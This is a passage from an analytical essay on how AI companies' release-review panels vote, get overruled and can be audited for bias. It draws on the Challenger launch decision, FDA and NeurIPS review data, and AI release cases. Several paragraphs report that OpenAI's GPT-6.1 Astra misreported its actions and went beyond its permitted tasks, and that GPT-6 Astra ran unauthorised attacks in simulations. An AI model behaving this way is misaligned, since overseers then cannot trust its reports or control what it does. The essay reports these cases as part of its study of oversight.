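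Votes are hard to keep secret on a small panel. A unanimous result reveals every vote, and almost half of the FDA committee votes that Urfalino and Costa examined were unanimous. If a panel of five splits four to one and four members say they approved, everyone knows who objected. The company would therefore have to forbid members to reveal their votes, because a right to stay silent does not protect a member when all the others disclose theirs.

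A secret vote also hides useful information from the decision-maker. An objection from the only virologist should count for more than one from a colleague who misread the laboratory results, but either one produces the same count of four to one. Written reasons help the decision-maker tell the two apart, although the virologist's reasons will often reveal who she is.

A company can also keep a record of how each reviewer voted while hiding the names from managers. The secretary who handles the private estimates could collect signed ballots, give the chief executive the count and the unsigned reasons, and keep the names under seal for the board or an outside auditor. If the company destroyed the individual votes, as the NIH does with its reviewers' scores, it could never find out whether the reviewers with the most shares were also the most likely to approve. Sealed ballots would protect reviewers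 only if they trusted the secretary, so the chief executive should not have sole power to appoint or dismiss the secretary.

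## What happens after the panel has voted: deadlines, dissent and overruling

When a panel only advises, as at OpenAI, someone else decides after the vote. That person may also have set the panel's deadline, and may see only a summary of its reasons. The decision can therefore lean towards release even if every reviewer voted on the evidence alone.

The invented panel of five from the previous section, voting by majority, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the panel reviews 1,000 models, of which 100 are unsafe. It blocks 84 of the unsafe models and 54 of the safe ones. Managers accept every approval but overrule a quarter of the blocks, and they are no better than the panel at spotting its mistakes. They release 21 of the blocked unsafe models and about 14 of the blocked safe ones. Overruling therefore raises the number of unsafe models released from 16 to 37.

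Managers who know something the panel doesn't can also correct its mistakes, but they need strong evidence of safety, which an approaching launch date does not provide. If a wrong release is 14 times as bad as a wrong block, a manager should overrule a block only when she is more than 93 per cent sure that the model is safe. Only 39 per cent of the models that this panel blocks are safe, so to be that sure she would need new evidence that is about 22 times as likely to turn up for a safe model as for an unsafe one.

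### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold had stiffened the rubber seals, known as O-rings, in a joint of one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through the joint. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, questioned the people who had argued about those seals the evening before the launch.

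NASA approved launches in four steps. Contractors certified their parts in writing, and project managers at NASA's centres reviewed them. The decision then went to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, and finally to Jesse Moore, a senior official at headquarters. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised its work.

On 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch might be about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous launch, the seals had been at 53°F (12°C), and gas had blown past the first of the two seals in a joint. In a telephone conference that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with the seals colder than 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said that he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.

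Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, rejected the reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said that he was appalled by it, but that he would not launch if Thiokol opposed the launch. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty.

Around ten engineers attended the private discussion. Two of them, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued strongly against launching, and Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour. Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, then said management had to decide and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager decided without polling the engineers. At about 11 pm, Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol recommended launching.

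Marshall's shuttle manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody answered. Boisjoly later said he had already done all he could and accepted management's right to decide. A chair who asks for objections after senior people have announced their answer may hear none, even when many people in the room object.

The managers had also reversed the burden of proof. In earlier reviews, Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers could not. Their evidence was mixed. Gas had also blown past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C), although Boisjoly considered the damage on the colder flight much worse. NASA had asked him for figures, and he had none beyond those he had already presented. This inconclusive evidence would have stopped the launch under the usual rule.

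Mulloy denied having told Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. The commission nevertheless concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its recommendation at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, this interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. In 1996 the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that over many flights engineers and managers had come to treat damage to the seals as normal, so they could follow their own rules and still make a disastrous decision. If she is right, a release panel should re-examine risks it has already accepted, as well as guard against pressure on the day of the decision.

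### How the objection disappeared

The people who approved the launch never learned of the argument.

| Who | What they knew before the launch |
|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers | Their case against launching, and their managers' reversal |
| Mulloy and Reinartz | Thiokol's first recommendation and its second, and that Thiokol's representative at the launch site still wanted a delay |
| William Lucas, Marshall's director | Some people at Thiokol had worried about the cold, but Thiokol and Marshall now agreed to launch |
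| Aldrich and Moore | Nothing about Thiokol's objection |

Reinartz's deputy had recommended alerting Aldrich, but Reinartz chose not to. At about 11.30 pm, he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich and discussed the weather for the booster recovery ships, but did not mention the seals. Mulloy told the commission that he had thought the seal issue was settled and was one for his own level to decide.

Officials higher up had lacked information for months. In July 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of damage to a seal, and Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers. In its chapter on the booster's history, the commission found that NASA had played down the joint's problems in management briefings even as those problems became more frequent and more severe.

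After the accident, the launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known of the 53°F recommendation, and Lucas said he would have objected if he had known how many engineers were opposed. Both men would have found it hard to say anything else by then, but the commission also thought a launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

A release panel's advice could lose detail in the same way. If four members approve a model and a virologist objects, the chair might write that the panel "recommends release after discussing biological risks". That sentence is accurate, but a chief executive who reads only the summary will not know that the one specialist disagreed.

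### GPT-4 in India

The earliest documented AI case involves a joint safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review AI systems before release. The Indian news outlet Madhyamam, relaying an investigation by The New Yorker, reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on the public in India without the board's approval and against OpenAI's advice.

Madhyamam's account is second-hand, but Microsoft has confirmed part of it. Frank Shaw, a company spokesman, first told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. After The New Yorker published its investigation, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India on its search engine, Bing.

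Tasha McCauley, then on OpenAI's board, reportedly learned of the test informally, after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Madhyamam also says that nobody had told OpenAI's leadership at the time, so it is unclear how much Altman knew. The researcher Jacob Hilton described the episode as "kind of completely ignored".

A study of the joint board's votes would have missed this case because there was no vote. Companies could make such cases rarer by having their deployment software block any public test that lacks sign-off.

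### Testing against a launch date

In 2024, some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to rush a new testing procedure for GPT-4o to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders, according to a Washington Post report also carried by the Sun Journal. Before the testing began, the company had already invited employees to a party to celebrate the model.

The report relied on three people who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. OpenAI told the newspaper it had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The sources' account is evidence of pressure but doesn't show that more time would have changed the result.

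A year later, OpenAI faced a similar complaint about its testing in general. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The newspaper had eight sources, according to Storyboard18, and insiders considered the testing less rigorous than before. But in its Preparedness Framework, published four days after Semafor's article, OpenAI argues that more frequent releases require automated tests that staff can run quickly, with deeper checks from time to time.

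Automated tests may indeed do in a day what once took a month. But if testers get less done, a file with no alarming results means less than it used to. Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous ability, and that testers have a 30 per cent chance of finding it in each week of work. If they find nothing, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is

- (0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7.2 per cent after one week
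- (0.1 × 0.7⁸) / (0.1 × 0.7⁸ + 0.9) ≈ 0.6 per cent after eight weeks.

The two files may look alike, but a panel that approves both for the same reason accepts about 11 times as much risk with the first. Reviewers can allow for this difference only if each file records how long the testers had and what they did not have time to try.

The default when a panel misses its deadline also matters. Unfinished tests count in favour of release if the company releases the model unless the panel objects by Friday, but against release if the company waits for the panel's approval. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can ask for more evidence, which is the right response when the evidence is incomplete, but leadership can go ahead without the group.

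### The release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Her on-the-record statement is better evidence than the anonymous accounts of GPT-4o, but it is still the company's own description of its conduct.

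*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately report its actions, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Jain also described a trade-off in which a model that keeps strictly within its permission may give up too easily on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was better at persisting than earlier models.

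The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 came at an awkward time, the day before the company's developer conference. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. He expected sceptics to call the announcement a publicity stunt, but pointed to signs that investors were reacting badly to news about unsafe models. Safety findings can therefore stop a release even when stopping it is expensive.

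It is unknown whether a panel stopped this release. CBS News, Rai and Jackson do not say who made the decision, what SAG advised or whether reviewers disagreed, and no later report appears to have settled these questions. SAG might have recommended against release and leadership agreed, which would be evidence that the panel has influence. Leadership might also have acted on the test results on its own, which would be little evidence either way.

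It is also hard to tell what standard OpenAI applied. Jackson notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had just reported that GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI may have had good reasons to release one model and hold back the other, but outsiders can't judge those reasons without the test results and the standard for both models. Jackson credits OpenAI for holding the model back and argues that governments should have the power to make that decision, since a competitor with the same results might choose differently.

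### "As targeted and non-disruptive as possible"

Under OpenAI's framework, when SAG recommends further action on a model, it should aim for the least disruptive recommendation that still mitigates the risk of severe harm. This instruction may change because OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

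There is a reasonable case for requiring reviewers to propose a narrow remedy. If a model is dangerous only because it answers certain questions about viruses, blocking those questions or limiting them to approved laboratories may reduce the risk as much as withholding the model. Reviewers who have to propose a narrow remedy must work out exactly what is wrong. And a chief executive may stop listening to a panel that responds to every doubt with a three-month delay.

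The Challenger engineers began with a narrow request. In the first telephone conference on 27 January, Thiokol thought NASA should delay the launch until noon or the afternoon. By the second, Thiokol was asking for a minimum launch temperature of 53°F. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that it might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. He might have found a delay of a few hours easier to accept, though nobody can know.

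The main argument against the instruction is that it can lead to the disruption from a delay being counted twice. Suppose that, based on the evidence, the model needs eight more weeks of tests. The panel wants to avoid disruption and asks for four. The chief executive, whose job includes weighing the disruption, assumes that safety requires only four and agrees to two. The model then gets a quarter of the extra testing it needed, even though both the panel and the chief executive tried to be reasonable.

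The wording also warns reviewers against asking for too much, without an equal warning against asking for too little. OpenAI does limit the instruction to measures that still mitigate severe harm, and SAG is supposed to recommend deployment only when it is confident in the safeguards. But in a doubtful case, reviewers have to judge what "still mitigates" means, and the instruction could bias them towards the less demanding measure.

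A panel could keep most of the benefit by working in two steps. Its members would first write down which measures would make the risk acceptable, without considering the schedule. If more than one measure would be enough, they would then recommend the least disruptive and list the others. The chief executive could still choose a weaker measure, but would know that it fell short of the panel's advice.

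### Safeguards for dissent

Companies can protect an objection at several points between the panel and the release.

| Safeguard | When it applies | Who receives the objection | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written minority opinion | Before the decision | The decision-maker | No |
| Direct line to the board | Before or after the decision | The directors | Only if the board acts |
| Written reason for overruling | At the decision | Anyone who later reads the file | No |
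| Protected reporting | Usually after a breach | Investigators or a regulator | Only if they have that power |
| Embedded external evaluators | During testing | The company and, in part, the public | Only if the company agrees |

A minority opinion takes little more than the time to write it. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol faxed NASA a recommendation to launch that only Kilminster, a Thiokol vice president, had signed. Boisjoly and Thompson, the engineers who had objected, could have added a page, but it would have helped only if NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had forwarded it to Aldrich, the shuttle program manager. A release panel's rules should therefore send dissents to the final decision-maker unedited. Every member should also sign either the recommendation or a dissent, so that nobody can mistake silence for agreement.

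Decision-makers seem to treat divided advice differently. The FDA, for example, followed its committees' unanimous recommendations more often than their split ones. This doesn't prove that the dissenters changed the agency's mind, because the agency often has its own doubts about the drugs that divide a committee.

Direct access to the board helps when the decision-maker is the obstacle. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a major release until safety concerns were resolved. The committee can use this power only if it hears of the concerns in time. The Preparedness Framework lets it demand reports from OpenAI's leadership, whose decision it is reviewing, but sets out no way for a SAG member to bring it an objection. McCauley's experience with the GPT-4 test suggests how much a board can miss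 when it depends on executives to raise a subject.

The company could instead automatically send the committee every dissent before the release date. Directors might then receive more objections than they have the time or expertise to assess. Forwarding only dissents shared by at least two panel members would reduce the number, but it would also exclude objections from a lone specialist, which are sometimes the ones the board most needs to hear.

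Making an executive explain in writing why she is overruling the panel gives her a reason to reconsider and lets others check her reasoning later. The explanation should identify what she knows that the panel did not. Having to explain a decision does not always prevent it. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after 10 of the 11 members of its advisory committee had voted against accepting a key trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. Three members resigned over the approval, but the agency published its reasons, so critics could examine them.

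Someone with authority also needs to read the explanations. The Rogers Commission found that NASA had no system requiring managers at every level to consider launch constraints and waivers. Mulloy could keep waiving the constraint on the seals because his superiors did not know it existed. A company could require board approval to overrule the panel a second time on the same type of risk, so that exceptions do not become routine.

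Reporting channels are meant for violations, so a reviewer who has been overruled may have nothing to report. OpenAI lets any employee report possible violations of its framework and promises to investigate. Testing a model on the public without a required approval would be a violation, but overruling SAG would not, because the framework gives leadership that right. Employees must also trust the channel. The three people who described the testing of GPT-4o feared retaliation and spoke to a newspaper. California's SB 53 now gives employees who assess catastrophic risks protection from retaliation, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report such risks.

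In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let external evaluators work inside the companies. These evaluators could check whether the panel's evidence matches how staff really use a model. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI doubts that published tests match real use, and told reporters that companies can't be trusted completely to describe their models' safety (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). However, Chan also called the AI tools that investigators had used to review agents' records "super, super unreliable", and embedded evaluators may have to rely on similar tools.

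The Gujarat trial is the best evidence that independent checks can change what companies do, since plants reduced their pollution once auditors reported it truthfully. But a regulator could act on those reports, whereas OpenAI's embedded evaluators have no vote on a release.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site in 1986, had good access but no authority. He argued for a delay while his colleagues were off the line and again after they had changed their recommendation. NASA's managers told him that the decision was not his concern and that they would pass on his comments as advice. When they telephoned Aldrich that night, they did not mention the seals. Embedded evaluators would be in a stronger position if their terms let them send findings straight to the board and required the company to wait for the board's answer before releasing the model.

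## Checking a panel's past decisions for bias

A board member or outside evaluator who suspects that a panel is biased towards release can check its past decisions. This requires detailed records of who judged what, and often more releases than an AI company makes in several years.

### What to record

The secretary who collects the reviewers' estimates is well placed to keep the records.

| For each release, record | So that an investigator can check |
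|---|---|
| Each reviewer's first estimate, final estimate and vote | Whether the discussion moved people, and in which direction |
| Their team, profession and number of earlier reviews | Whether people with different backgrounds judge the same model differently |
| Their shares, planned sales, bonuses and outside contracts at the time | Whether those with the most to gain are more lenient |
| The order of speaking and voting | Whether later speakers follow earlier ones |
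| The exact version of the file, and anything else the reviewer had seen | Whether people who disagreed had read the same evidence |
| How the company chose the reviewers | Whether a comparison between panels is fair |
| Management's decision and later events | Whether the estimates came true |

The secretary has to write this down at the time, because people who know how a release turned out may misremember what they expected. Gaps in the record are also hard to fill later. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders but had no direct record of the reviewers' experience. They used age instead, so they could not separate the effect of experience from that of generation.

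Corrections can also make a record inconsistent. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe how chairs at the NeurIPS conference changed some decisions in 2021 without updating the rest of the form. Nine papers were apparently left recorded as rejections that the chairs were still willing to "bump down". A secretary can avoid this by adding each change as a new, dated entry and keeping the old one.

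The records should also cover models that bypass the panel, as GPT-4 did in Microsoft's test in India.

### Comparing reviewers on the same release

Comparing reviewers' average risk estimates can mislead when the reviewers have judged different models. Suppose a product manager puts the risk at 5 per cent for model 1 and 10 per cent for model 2, while a safety researcher puts it at 15 per cent for model 2 and 40 per cent for model 3. The product manager's average is 20 points lower, but mostly because she never saw model 3. Their estimates differ by 5 points on model 2, the only one they both judged.

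With a regression, an investigator can make this comparison for many reviewers and models at once:

estimate = aᵢ + β × product + error

Here aᵢ is a separate intercept for release i, and "product" is 1 for reviewers from product teams and 0 for everyone else. The intercept accounts for anything that raises or lowers all the estimates for that release, such as how dangerous the model is, so β is the average gap between product staff's estimates and their colleagues' estimates for the same models.

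Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, fitted a related model to about 6,000 review scores from NeurIPS 2014. They split each score into the quality that all reviewers saw in the paper, the reviewer's usual strictness or leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. These parts had variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so strictness explained less than a tenth of the variation. Small differences in strictness can still decide borderline cases. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* cites a statistical model of 18,959 NIH grant applications, in which reviewer bias influenced as much as a quarter of funding decisions.

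The intercepts also absorb any bias that the whole panel shares. If every reviewer's estimates are 10 points too low, every intercept is 10 points too low and β stays the same. For the same reason, an investigator can't measure the effect of owning shares on a panel where everybody owns them, though she can compare large holdings with small ones. If the product staff also have the largest holdings, she can't separate the effect of the job from the effect of the holdings. A reliable gap between groups could still reflect knowledge that only one group has.

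Someone checking a panel's past decisions for bias should use the reviewers' first estimates, since their final ones reflect what colleagues said. To study how the meeting affected the estimates, she can test whether the change from first to final estimate depends on who spoke earlier.

### How many releases this takes

Suppose the same six reviewers have judged 12 releases. The three from product teams tend to approve 80 per cent of models and the three from safety teams 60 per cent. Each group has cast 36 votes. If all the votes are independent, the standard error of the gap between the groups is

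√(0.8 × 0.2 / 36 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 36) ≈ 10.5 points

At the usual 5 per cent level, a gap counts as significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors, or about 21 points. The true gap is 20 points, so the investigator has only about a 47 per cent chance of detecting it. For an 80 per cent chance, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2² ≈ 79 votes

If each group casts three votes on each release, detecting a 20-point gap between the groups would take 27 releases, or four and a half years for a company that makes six a year. Detecting a 10-point gap, such as 75 against 65 per cent, would take 109 releases.

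A company that finds no significant gap after 12 releases has little evidence that its panel is fair. If the observed gap were 20 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −1 to 41 points. An investigator should report the whole interval, because a company that reports only significant gaps will tend to overstate their size.

Real votes are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the members of each group share some mistakes that the other group does not make, so that the errors of any two members of the same group have a correlation of 0.3. Three votes then give as much information as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.3) ≈ 1.9 independent ones, and the investigator needs about 42 releases.

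Even with hundreds of releases, the company could not tell whether the gap comes from the reviewers' jobs or from these six personalities. There are 20 ways to divide six people between two job groups, with three in each. If jobs made no difference, one group would still contain the three most lenient people in 2 of the 20, or 10 per cent. With four people in each group, the figure falls to 2 in 70, or about 3 per cent. To learn about product staff in general, the company has to include more of them, and rotating the panel would help.

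An investigator needs fewer releases when numerical estimates are available. A vote shows only whether a reviewer's estimate was above or below her limit, while the estimate also shows by how much. Suppose the estimates follow a bell curve on some suitable scale, and all reviewers approve a release when their estimate is below the same limit. Approval rates of 80 and 60 per cent then correspond to average estimates about 0.59 standard deviations apart. The table shows how many releases would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting this gap, again assuming independence.

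| Data | Needed per group | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 79 | 27 |
| Estimates | 46 | 16 |
| Estimates, with an intercept for each release | 23 | 8 |

The last row assumes that differences between the models account for half the variation, roughly the same share as differences between papers at NeurIPS 2014. The intercepts remove that half. Risk estimates are also useful when the panel is unanimous. If six reviewers all approve a model, the two groups' votes are identical, but the product staff may have estimated the risk at 2 per cent and the safety staff at 8 per cent.

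### Random draws and changes of rule

When a company draws its reviewers by lot, an investigator can compare whole panels as well as individual reviewers. This lets her see how the mix of people changes the recommendation, including any influence members have on one another.

Suppose six releases went to panels with a majority of product staff, which approved all six, and six went to panels with a majority of safety staff, which approved three. This difference could be due to chance. If panel composition had no effect, all three rejections would fall on the safety-majority panels about 9 per cent of the time (in 20 of 220 possible arrangements). The studies of US appeals courts could detect effects of a few percentage points because they covered thousands of cases. Even with a larger sample, a difference in approval rates would not show which kind of panel was right.

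An investigator can also compare votes before and after the company changes a rule. But other things may change at the same time, as they did when all the FDA's committees switched to simultaneous voting in 2007. A company may also change a rule just after a run of bad decisions. If the run was partly bad luck, the next year would probably have been better under the old rule too.

Both problems shrink if the company tosses a coin for each release to decide whether the panel uses the old procedure or the new one. The company would need to do this for years to collect enough releases, and some managers will dislike using a procedure they believe is worse. It could limit the trial to choices where the better option is in doubt, such as whether to share every estimate or only the average.

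### One file, two panels

Having two groups review the same file shows how much the decision depends on who reviews it. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS chose about 10 per cent of submitted papers at random and sent each to two independent committees. In 2021 the committees did not know about the experiment. Beygelzimer and colleagues compared the results.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
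| Papers with two decisions | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees agreed on about three-quarters of papers, mostly because both rejected them. Each committee would have rejected half of the papers that the other accepted. Two release panels that rarely block anything would also agree often, mostly because both approve the same models. If each panel blocked 10 per cent of models independently at random, they would agree 82 per cent of the time, yet each would release nine-tenths of the models that the other blocked. A company should therefore report how often a second panel confirms a block, as well as how often the panels agree overall.

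Some of the disagreement was mild. When the researchers counted two decisions as consistent if a chair had marked the paper as a close call, the 2021 figure fell from 23 to 16 per cent. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions, each unanimously. In some other cases, one committee had found a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. Few chairs changed their minds after seeing the other committee's reviews. In their feedback on split decisions, chairs called the paper borderline in 48 per cent of responses, stood by their own committee in 45 per cent and preferred the other's decision in 7 per cent.

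The committees agreed much less about which papers raised ethical concerns. One set flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three were on both lists. A release panel also has to notice dangers that nobody has pointed out, and this result suggests that a second panel might produce a very different list of dangers.

The two experiments showed no sign that reviewing at NeurIPS became more arbitrary between 2014 and 2021, though many researchers thought it had, and the conference received more than five times as many papers in 2021. But the 2014 experiment covered only 166 papers, so its figure has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, and the experiments could have missed a modest change.

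The reviewers' discussions hardly brought the two committees closer to agreement. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before the authors replied and the reviewers talked, and 0.586 afterwards.

In an experiment on US health grants, discussion seems to have made panels differ more from one another. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 experienced NIH reviewers for four mock panels and drew the panels' cases from the same 25 real applications. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

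| Agreement (alpha) | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Between reviewers on the same panel | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Between panels | 0.23 | −0.05 |

For example, two panels reviewed the same application, and the assigned reviewers on each began with an average score of 3, on a scale where 1 is best and 9 is worst. On one panel, they were about to settle on 4 when the chair remarked that this was a very favorable score for an application with such serious problems. All three changed to 5. The other panel's reviewers finished at 3. Someone who watched only one of the meetings would have seen reviewers reach agreement, without learning that the other panel had settled on a different score.

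Four panels are a small sample, and the applications were unusually alike. All 25 eventually won funding, though nine of them had failed in the version that the panels read. When cases are similar in quality, even good reviewers will seem to disagree about their order. The usual measure of reliability is

variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance between reviewers of the same case)

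If the variance between cases and the variance among reviewers' scores for the same case are both 4, reliability is 0.5. If an investigator keeps only similar cases and the variance between cases falls to 0.5, reliability drops to 0.11, even though the reviewers are just as careful.

In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee measured how reliably reviewers scored 72 applications to a biomedical research programme. Reliability was around 0.4 over the full range of applications but close to zero, and sometimes exactly zero, among the best. They therefore warn against reading too much into Pier, Brauer and colleagues' *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), which found no agreement among 43 reviewers in the NIH experiment. A release panel may look arbitrary for the same reason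 if the company sends it only models that staff already expect to pass.

Two panels can agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that choose papers by counting their references. Their decisions would be perfectly consistent but have nothing to do with quality. Two panels of employees could likewise share a bias towards release. To look for bias, the company has to make the panels differ in one respect. It could tell only one panel the planned launch date, then check whether that panel is more lenient over many files.

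Hesselberg and colleagues consider a second panel usually too expensive for research funders. Organisations with plenty of data can instead simulate one from ordinary review records, which is cheaper. *The Review Lottery* did this for a second committee, and its result closely matched the disagreement that NeurIPS measured in 2021. AI companies make too few releases to use this method.

A company that uses two panels has to keep the product team from favouring one of them. For 50 papers at NeurIPS, authors commented only on the copy with the higher scores. The secretary could prevent this by sending every answer from the product team to both panels. The company also needs a rule for split decisions before it starts. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. For a model that might cause severe harm, it would be safer to wait if either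 panel objects.

### Separating the parts of noise

In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide the scatter between people who judge the same cases into parts. Level noise comes from some people being stricter on average than others. Pattern noise comes from people reacting differently to particular cases, such as a reviewer who is relaxed about most risks but severe about cyberattacks. Part of pattern noise is occasion noise, which makes the same person judge the same case differently on another day. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, a paper that applies these ideas to cancer treatment, gives the formula:

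system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

A company can measure the parts by running a noise audit, in which several people independently judge the same cases. In this invented audit, three reviewers each estimate the risk from three models as a percentage.

| Reviewer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 | 26 | 16 |
| B | 4 | 20 | 36 | 20 |
| C | 14 | 30 | 28 | 24 |
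| Average | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

The reviewers' averages have a standard deviation of 3.3 points, which is the level noise. Reviewer A's average is 4 points below the overall average of 20, so one would expect her to put model 1 at 6 per cent, 4 points below that model's average. She put it at 12, and the difference of 6 points is part of the pattern noise. Over the whole table, pattern noise is 4.9 points, and the total is

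√(3.3² + 4.9²) ≈ 5.9 points

The company can measure occasion noise by asking the same people to judge the same files again some months later. If their two answers typically differ by 4 points, occasion noise² is 4² / 2 = 8, because both answers contribute noise to the difference. That is a third of the pattern noise² of 24, and the other 16 reflects stable differences in how the reviewers see particular models.

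If level noise (the differences in how strict reviewers usually are) is large, the company can train reviewers to use the scale the same way, or correct for each person's usual strictness. But level noise seems to be a small part of the noise in peer review. At NeurIPS 2014 it accounted for about 16 per cent of the noise variance. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that correcting for every reviewer's usual strictness would reduce disagreement at the Norwegian funders by only about 1.5 per cent. They expect clearer criteria and more structured forms to help more, though not a great deal. Release reviewers who own shares might differ more in leniency than these scientists did, but nobody has measured this.

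Comparing only average leniency can also miss a bias that affects one type of risk. If product staff are lenient about cyber risks and strict about biological ones, the two biases may cancel out in the regression. An investigator can estimate a separate β for each type of risk, but each estimate will then be based on fewer releases.

The tests reviewers rely on can contain noise as well. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* examined the human answers used as the standard for two AI tests. Noise in those answers changed the measured performance of people and of systems such as ChatGPT, often by statistically significant margins.

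### Judging old files again

Reviewing old files lets a company collect in weeks estimates that might otherwise take years to gather. Six reviewers who each judge 15 old files add 45 estimates per group, almost the 46 needed in the earlier example. The organiser can include both models that were plainly harmless and models that plainly needed stronger safeguards, so that the cases aren't too similar. She can also repeat a file under another name to measure occasion noise.

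She can also plant a fault in some of the files, such as a log in which the testing software crashes on the hardest tasks. Because she knows the fault is there, she can count how many reviewers in each group find it. If safety staff notice it in 70 per cent of files and product staff in 40 per cent, she has evidence that safety staff read more carefully, which ordinary votes cannot give her.

A reviewer given an old file may recognise the model and know that nothing terrible happened after its release, or may find the model harmless by today's standards. The organiser can remove names and dates, use reviewers who joined later, and state which tools and safeguards existed at the time, but she cannot recreate the pressure of a real launch. Reviewers with nothing at stake may be stricter than they would be the week before a release, so finding no bias on old files does not rule out that the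 panel gives in to that pressure.

### Scoring estimates against events

Comparisons between reviewers show that they differ. To find out who is closer to the truth, the company needs outcomes. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple score for weather forecasts in 1950, and forecasters still use it:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A forecast's score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a reviewer gives a 10 per cent chance that outside testers will break a model's safeguards within 60 days. She scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the testers fail and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if they succeed.

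Reviewers get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a reviewer believes that the chance is 30 per cent and reports it, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she reports 10 per cent to please her manager, it rises to 0.25, which is worse. The company can also check whether she tends to overestimate or underestimate risk. If events that she called 10 per cent likely happen a quarter of the time, she is underestimating it.

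The score works poorly for the harms that matter most because they are rare. Suppose each release has a 1 per cent chance of causing severe harm, and one reviewer always estimates the chance at 1 per cent while another always estimates it at zero. There is an 82 per cent chance that 20 releases will cause no severe harm, and in that case the reviewer who always said zero will have the better score.

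A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. If a reviewer puts the risk at 20 per cent and the company strengthens the safeguards in response, a year without the event does not prove her wrong. The ballot should state which safeguards each estimate assumes, and the company should score the estimate only if it released the model with those safeguards.

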